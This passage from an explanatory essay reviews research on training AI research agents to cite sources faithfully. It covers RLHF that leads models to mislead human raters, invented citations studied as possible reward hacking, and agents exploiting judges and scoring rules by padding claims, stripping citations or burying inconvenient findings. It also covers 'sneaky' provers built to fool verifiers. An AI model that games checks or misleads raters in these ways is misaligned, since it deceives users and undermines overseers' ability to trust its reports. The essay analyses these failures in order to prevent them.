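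In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. After the model was trained with RLHF, people accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming tasks.

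That evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. Rewarding approval can still encourage a model to mislead raters, as they acknowledge, but the 2024 percentages are a poor estimate of how often this happens.

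### The fake-citation study

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026), Naboulsi tested whether invented citations fit this pattern. Naboulsi pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis methods, putting them on record before any model answered a question. The 900 questions covered US case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation.

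The main analysis compared 12 versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They came from three model families and ranged from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each family included a base model, trained only to continue text, and three versions from later stages of training, known collectively as post-training. A follow-up analysis added three more versions, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

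Every model answered each question under several prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and another also requested at least two academic citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

| Models | Question only | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

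The two changes differ by 47.8 points, which measures the interaction between post-training and being asked for citations. A third prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. Among post-trained models, the share of answers with invented citations was about 28 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for sources than when it asked for length, so longer answers do not fully explain the effect.

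Base models rarely cite anything, so their low rates don't mean that they are more honest. In the follow-up with 15 versions, the interaction fell to 41.5 points, mainly because one added base model also invented more citations when asked for them. An answer with more citations also has more chances to include an invented one, and adjusting for the number of citations made the interaction much smaller in the follow-up but did not eliminate it.

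Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise the rate most for obscure works, where a model is unlikely to remember the right citation and an honest answer would admit it. The prediction failed because the rise for obscure works, from an estimated 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the final stage, was not significantly steeper than the rise for well-known works. With 12 versions, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The follow-up raised that chance to 83% and still found no such effect.

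Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Compared with base models, the odds of an invented citation were about 10 times as high after this stage and 17 times as high after the next one, which trains on preferences between answers. Imitation doesn't reward approval, so this pattern makes reward hacking a less likely explanation, although the model may have picked up habits from example answers written by models that were trained on approval.

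To test whether a crude reward would favor the post-trained models, Naboulsi built a preference model that used only surface features of the citations: their number, whether they had the usual format, and whether the authors and venues looked plausible. It favored the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs from a model family not included in its training data, but in only 52% of pairs with the same number of citations. Naboulsi takes this as evidence that the preference model rewards almost nothing but the number of citations.

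The evidence about quantity is convincing, but the equal-count comparison is weak evidence about the other features. Of its 904 pairs, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything, and each tie counted as half a win. The preference model chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48 pairs. That model also seems to have been trained to tell post-trained answers from base ones, not on people's ratings. So the results show that counting sources could reward this behavior, but not that any company's training does.

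Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. Post-trained models also follow instructions better, so a model that can't look anything up may invent sources because someone asked for them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the reward during training.

The percentages are approximate because an AI judge decided which citations were invented. In a hand-check of 150 citations, the judge found about 78% of the invented ones, and about 22% of those it called invented were real. The models also answered without searching the web, and the study included no closed commercial models, so its rates don't apply to current research agents. Still, rewarding citations without checking that they exist is an unnecessary risk, since software can easily look them up.

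### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

In a September 2026 study of post-rationalization, Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that an agent trained to answer correctly also learns to cite the passages it uses. Post-rationalization means producing an answer first and then attaching a citation that seems to fit.

In the test described earlier, the researchers inserted four words from a model's sentence into a passage the model had not cited, to see whether the citation would move to that passage. They always chose the four consecutive words with the most letters.

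They also needed a control without the planted words, because a model might cite that passage anyway. In the main test, the control rate is essentially zero, because removing the words restores the original input exactly and the software always gives the same answer to the same input. In a variant, the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere, and 79% to 90% of the new answers cited it. Without the planted words, the figure was 100%, because the researchers had selected those passages for being cited. The high rate with the planted words is therefore not evidence that they attracted citations.

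The study compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. For each question, all four models received the same five passages. The table shows how often citations moved in the main test.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
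| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the original model's result as roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. This matches two of the three sets, but the rate on QAMPARI was one in eleven. No agent did significantly better than the original model, and R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth.

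The study could reliably detect only changes of at least about seven percentage points. A drop that large would halve the 14% rate on NQ, so training could have reduced the rate by a quarter without producing a detectable change. The agents also could not run their own searches, although they had been trained to. Once the researchers add the words, the altered passage does contain part of the claim, so some models may only have been following the instruction to answer from the passages.

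The result makes sense because the reward does not depend on which passage an agent cites. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the test to training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would need no judge model. But they always added the words at the end of a passage, so an agent might learn to ignore the last few words instead of learning to cite the passages it used. Varying the position would make that harder.

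### Rewarding the use of evidence

Another approach is to reward the steps between the search and the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called VERITAS, which builds on Search-R1. Search-R1 writes down its reasoning, searches, reads the results, reasons again and then answers. VERITAS adds a small reward when the reasoning after a search properly uses the results. One version also rewards final answers that appear in the reasoning just before them.

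Rewarding an agent for using evidence requires a way to judge whether it did. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a smaller model on most of them, because running Claude throughout training would have cost too much. The smaller model agreed with a person on 91 of 100 examples. In the final reward, using the evidence counted for one-twentieth as much as a correct answer.

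The table shows averages over seven sets of short questions. The VERITAS rows are for the version that adds only the reward for using evidence.

| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning uses the evidence | Answer follows from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| VERITAS, added after one pass through the data | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
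| VERITAS, from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | not reported |

The format reward left accuracy almost unchanged, but the agent often moved straight from one search to the next without discussing the results. A format check can't detect this, since an agent can fill in every required part without using the evidence.

Xu, Wu and colleagues found that their agent was less accurate when they added their reward from the start than when they introduced it gradually. They conclude that adding it from the start led the agent to exploit it. Giving the reward too much weight also reduced accuracy. But the agent that received the reward from the start was still about as accurate as Search-R1, so the evidence of harm is modest.

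The gain in evidence use is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because the same small judge supplied the reward and measured the result. An agent that learns to exploit the judge's mistakes will seem to use evidence better even if it doesn't. The judge was compared with human labels on examples from before training, so a person should also label examples from the trained agent. VERITAS also gives short answers without citations, so good results wouldn't show that a report cites the right pages.

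### Rewarding the right source

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent for finding a particular source. They took passages from published papers, removed the citation from each, and had the agent search a scholarly database for the missing paper. The agent received a reward of 1 if it chose the paper the original author had cited and 0 otherwise. It could choose only papers that its searches had found, so it couldn't invent one.

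Training on 350 passages raised a small model's success rate on 299 new passages from 49.4% to 59.8%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The share of searches that found the right paper rose from 58.6% to 68.1%, while the share of found papers that the agent then chose rose from 84.2% to 87.7%. Training also improved the agent's results on medical papers, though all the training passages came from computer science.

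The reward is hard to fake because a program compares the agent's choice with a recorded paper. For the council's report, such training might help an agent cite the real paper by Ruiz and Haddad instead of garbling the reference. But it would not teach the agent to report the paper's findings correctly, because the program doesn't check whether the source supports the claim.

It also treats the original author's choice of source as final, so an agent gets no reward for finding a better one. The agent may also learn to prefer papers that everyone cites out of habit. Choi and colleagues present the method as one stage of a larger system in which another component checks whether the sources support the claims.

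### Scoring a whole report

A developer who wants to reward support directly has to turn many verdicts into one score. Suppose report A contains 10 claims, all supported, and report B contains 40, of which 34 are supported and 6 are not. A rule that rewards the supported share gives A 100% and B 85%. Another rule adds one point for each supported claim and subtracts *k* points for each unsupported one:

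- Report A scores 10.
- Report B scores 34 − 6*k*.

B scores higher when 34 − 6*k* > 10, which means that *k* is below 4.

| Scoring rule | Report A | Report B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported share | 100% | 85% | A |
| Points, *k* = 1 | 10 | 28 | B |
| Points, *k* = 4 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Points, *k* = 6 | 10 | −2 | A |

The value of *k* also determines how sure the agent should be before it includes a claim. If a claim has a probability *q* of being supported, adding it changes the score by *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive when *q* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 1, the agent gains by adding any claim that is more likely than not to have support. With *k* = 4, it needs to be more than 80% sure. A single value can't suit every claim, because an error about classroom temperatures could do the council far more harm than an error about the number of schools.

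An agent can get a perfect supported share by writing only one safe sentence. It can also raise its share by adding obvious facts. The points rule discourages one-sentence reports but rewards padding. If B's agent splits each of its 34 supported claims into three and leaves the unsupported ones whole, it scores 102 − 6*k* and beats A whenever *k* is below about 15, although readers learn nothing new. To limit this, the developer should use the same splitter for every report and give no points for trivial or repeated claims.

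If only cited claims are scored, an agent can also remove the citations from its doubtful claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) addresses this by having a judge decide whether each uncited sentence needs a source. An uncited factual statement gets zero for support, while a transition, summary or reasoning step gets full marks. An agent might therefore learn to present a doubtful fact as its own conclusion.

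*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) limits the reward for quantity by restricting each paragraph to 12 citations. It also sets the citation precision score to zero if any citation is invented. This strongly deters the first invented citation, but a second one doesn't lower the score any further.

Developers also need to test whether such rewards improve the citations in finished reports. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) used citation-aware rewards to train search agents and then had them write research reports. A judge scored the reports on comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability, so the scores don't show whether the cited sources support the claims.

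### Rewards and omissions

Neither rule would stop the council's agent from leaving out the study on heating costs. The omission wouldn't affect its score under the supported-share rule and would lower it by one point under the points rule, the same as leaving out the number of schools.

To penalize omissions, the developer needs a list of findings that a good report should contain, perhaps drawn from a fixed candidate pool. Suppose the list has four major findings, and a report loses five points for each one it omits. If A omits three and B omits one, A's score falls to −5. With *k* = 4, B's score falls to 5, so B scores higher.

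An agent could exploit this rule too, by mentioning every major finding briefly and making the inconvenient ones easy to miss. It might write that the roofs save money "despite some effect on heating", which mentions the subject but hides the conclusion. The score should therefore depend on whether the report states what the finding changes. The list covers only what the developer knew about, so it may not help much with questions where nobody has collected the evidence in advance.

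### What random human audits add

The points so far assume a perfect checker. An agent trained against an automated checker can learn its biases. Suppose the checker catches only 10% of claims that omit a qualifier found in a table heading. With *k* = 4, such claims earn an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points each, so training encourages the agent to write more of them.

Random human audits can remove the agent's incentive to make these errors. If people audit 5% of all claims and recognize 60% of the errors they see, they catch 3% of errors. To cancel the gain of 0.5 points per error, the penalty for each error they catch would have to be about 17 points (0.5 / 0.03). The agent can't avoid the audits by learning which claims the software flags, because people also check claims the software passes.

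Using audits as part of the reward would be expensive, though. Training on 10,000 reports with 40 claims each would require 20,000 human checks, or $100,000 at $5 each. The penalties would also be so rare that the agent might learn from them slowly.

A cheaper option is to use the audits to monitor the checker. Labeling 500 random claims at several points during training would cost $2,500 each time and show whether the checker is missing more errors than before. Measurements from before training aren't enough, because the agent's writing changes as it learns. If the automated score rises while the share of claims with real support falls, the developer should stop training the agent and retrain the checker.

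Auditors can be misled too, so they should compare each claim with its source instead of rating how convincing the report seems. They should also spend some time searching for evidence that the report leaves out.

### Training against a weaker checker

Developers can also train the writer and the checker together. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school-level math problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them.

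The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practices two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that do.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

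The sneaky role prevents the prover from succeeding just by sounding convincing, because the verifier is repeatedly trained on solutions that fooled its earlier versions. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. People had more trouble judging the later sneaky solutions, though the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

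The method worked with verifiers trained using about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and people found the solutions hard to follow. The researchers had not fully tuned these versions, so the limits on verifier size are uncertain.

Math problems have known answers, so the researchers can tell whether a solution is sneaky or helpful. Reports don't, but a developer could create known errors by having the sneaky model change supported claims so that their sources no longer support them. The checker would learn to find these errors while the sneaky model learned to hide them better. Nobody would need to know whether the claims are true to train the checker to judge whether the sources support them. The checker would learn to find omissions only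 if the sneaky model also removed important evidence.

### Whether checkability costs usefulness

The strongest evidence that training for checkability reduces accuracy comes from the same experiment. The prover that learned to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only on correctness, about 60% compared with 80% according to a later paper. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

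Research reports could suffer in a similar way. When Chaganti used software to remove or repair unsupported claims, the remaining claims were better supported, but the reports used less of the relevant evidence. Penalties for unsupported claims may also lead an agent to avoid estimates, judgments and conclusions that combine several sources, because these are the hardest claims to check. The council needs such a conclusion to decide whether to paint the roofs, even if the report's individual facts about paint are all well supported.

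Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, reply that the loss comes from training one model to be both correct and checkable. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a separate "translator" to rewrite the solver's solutions, without changing the answers, so that a small verifier could check them.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
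| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so making solutions checkable barely reduced accuracy. When the solver was wrong, the translator lost points if the verifier rated its solution more convincing than average. Without this penalty, the translator could have learned to write clear and persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

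The result answers only part of the objection. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily, although they observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured. They also acknowledge that the single model may have done so badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The 22.3% therefore probably exaggerates how much combining the two jobs hurts performance. The experiment also used small models on school-level math.

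The agent in VERITAS became slightly more accurate when it earned a reward for using evidence. That gain disappeared when the reward came too early, so it depends on the details of the training.

Splitting the work on research reports between two models seems a sensible design to test. One could investigate freely and reach a conclusion, and the other could rewrite the result to quote exact passages, separate the claims and state the assumptions. The second model should also be able to send a claim back or mark it as unsupported. If it has to keep every claim, it may attach a plausible source to one that came from memory, as the council's agent did with the handbook on white paint.
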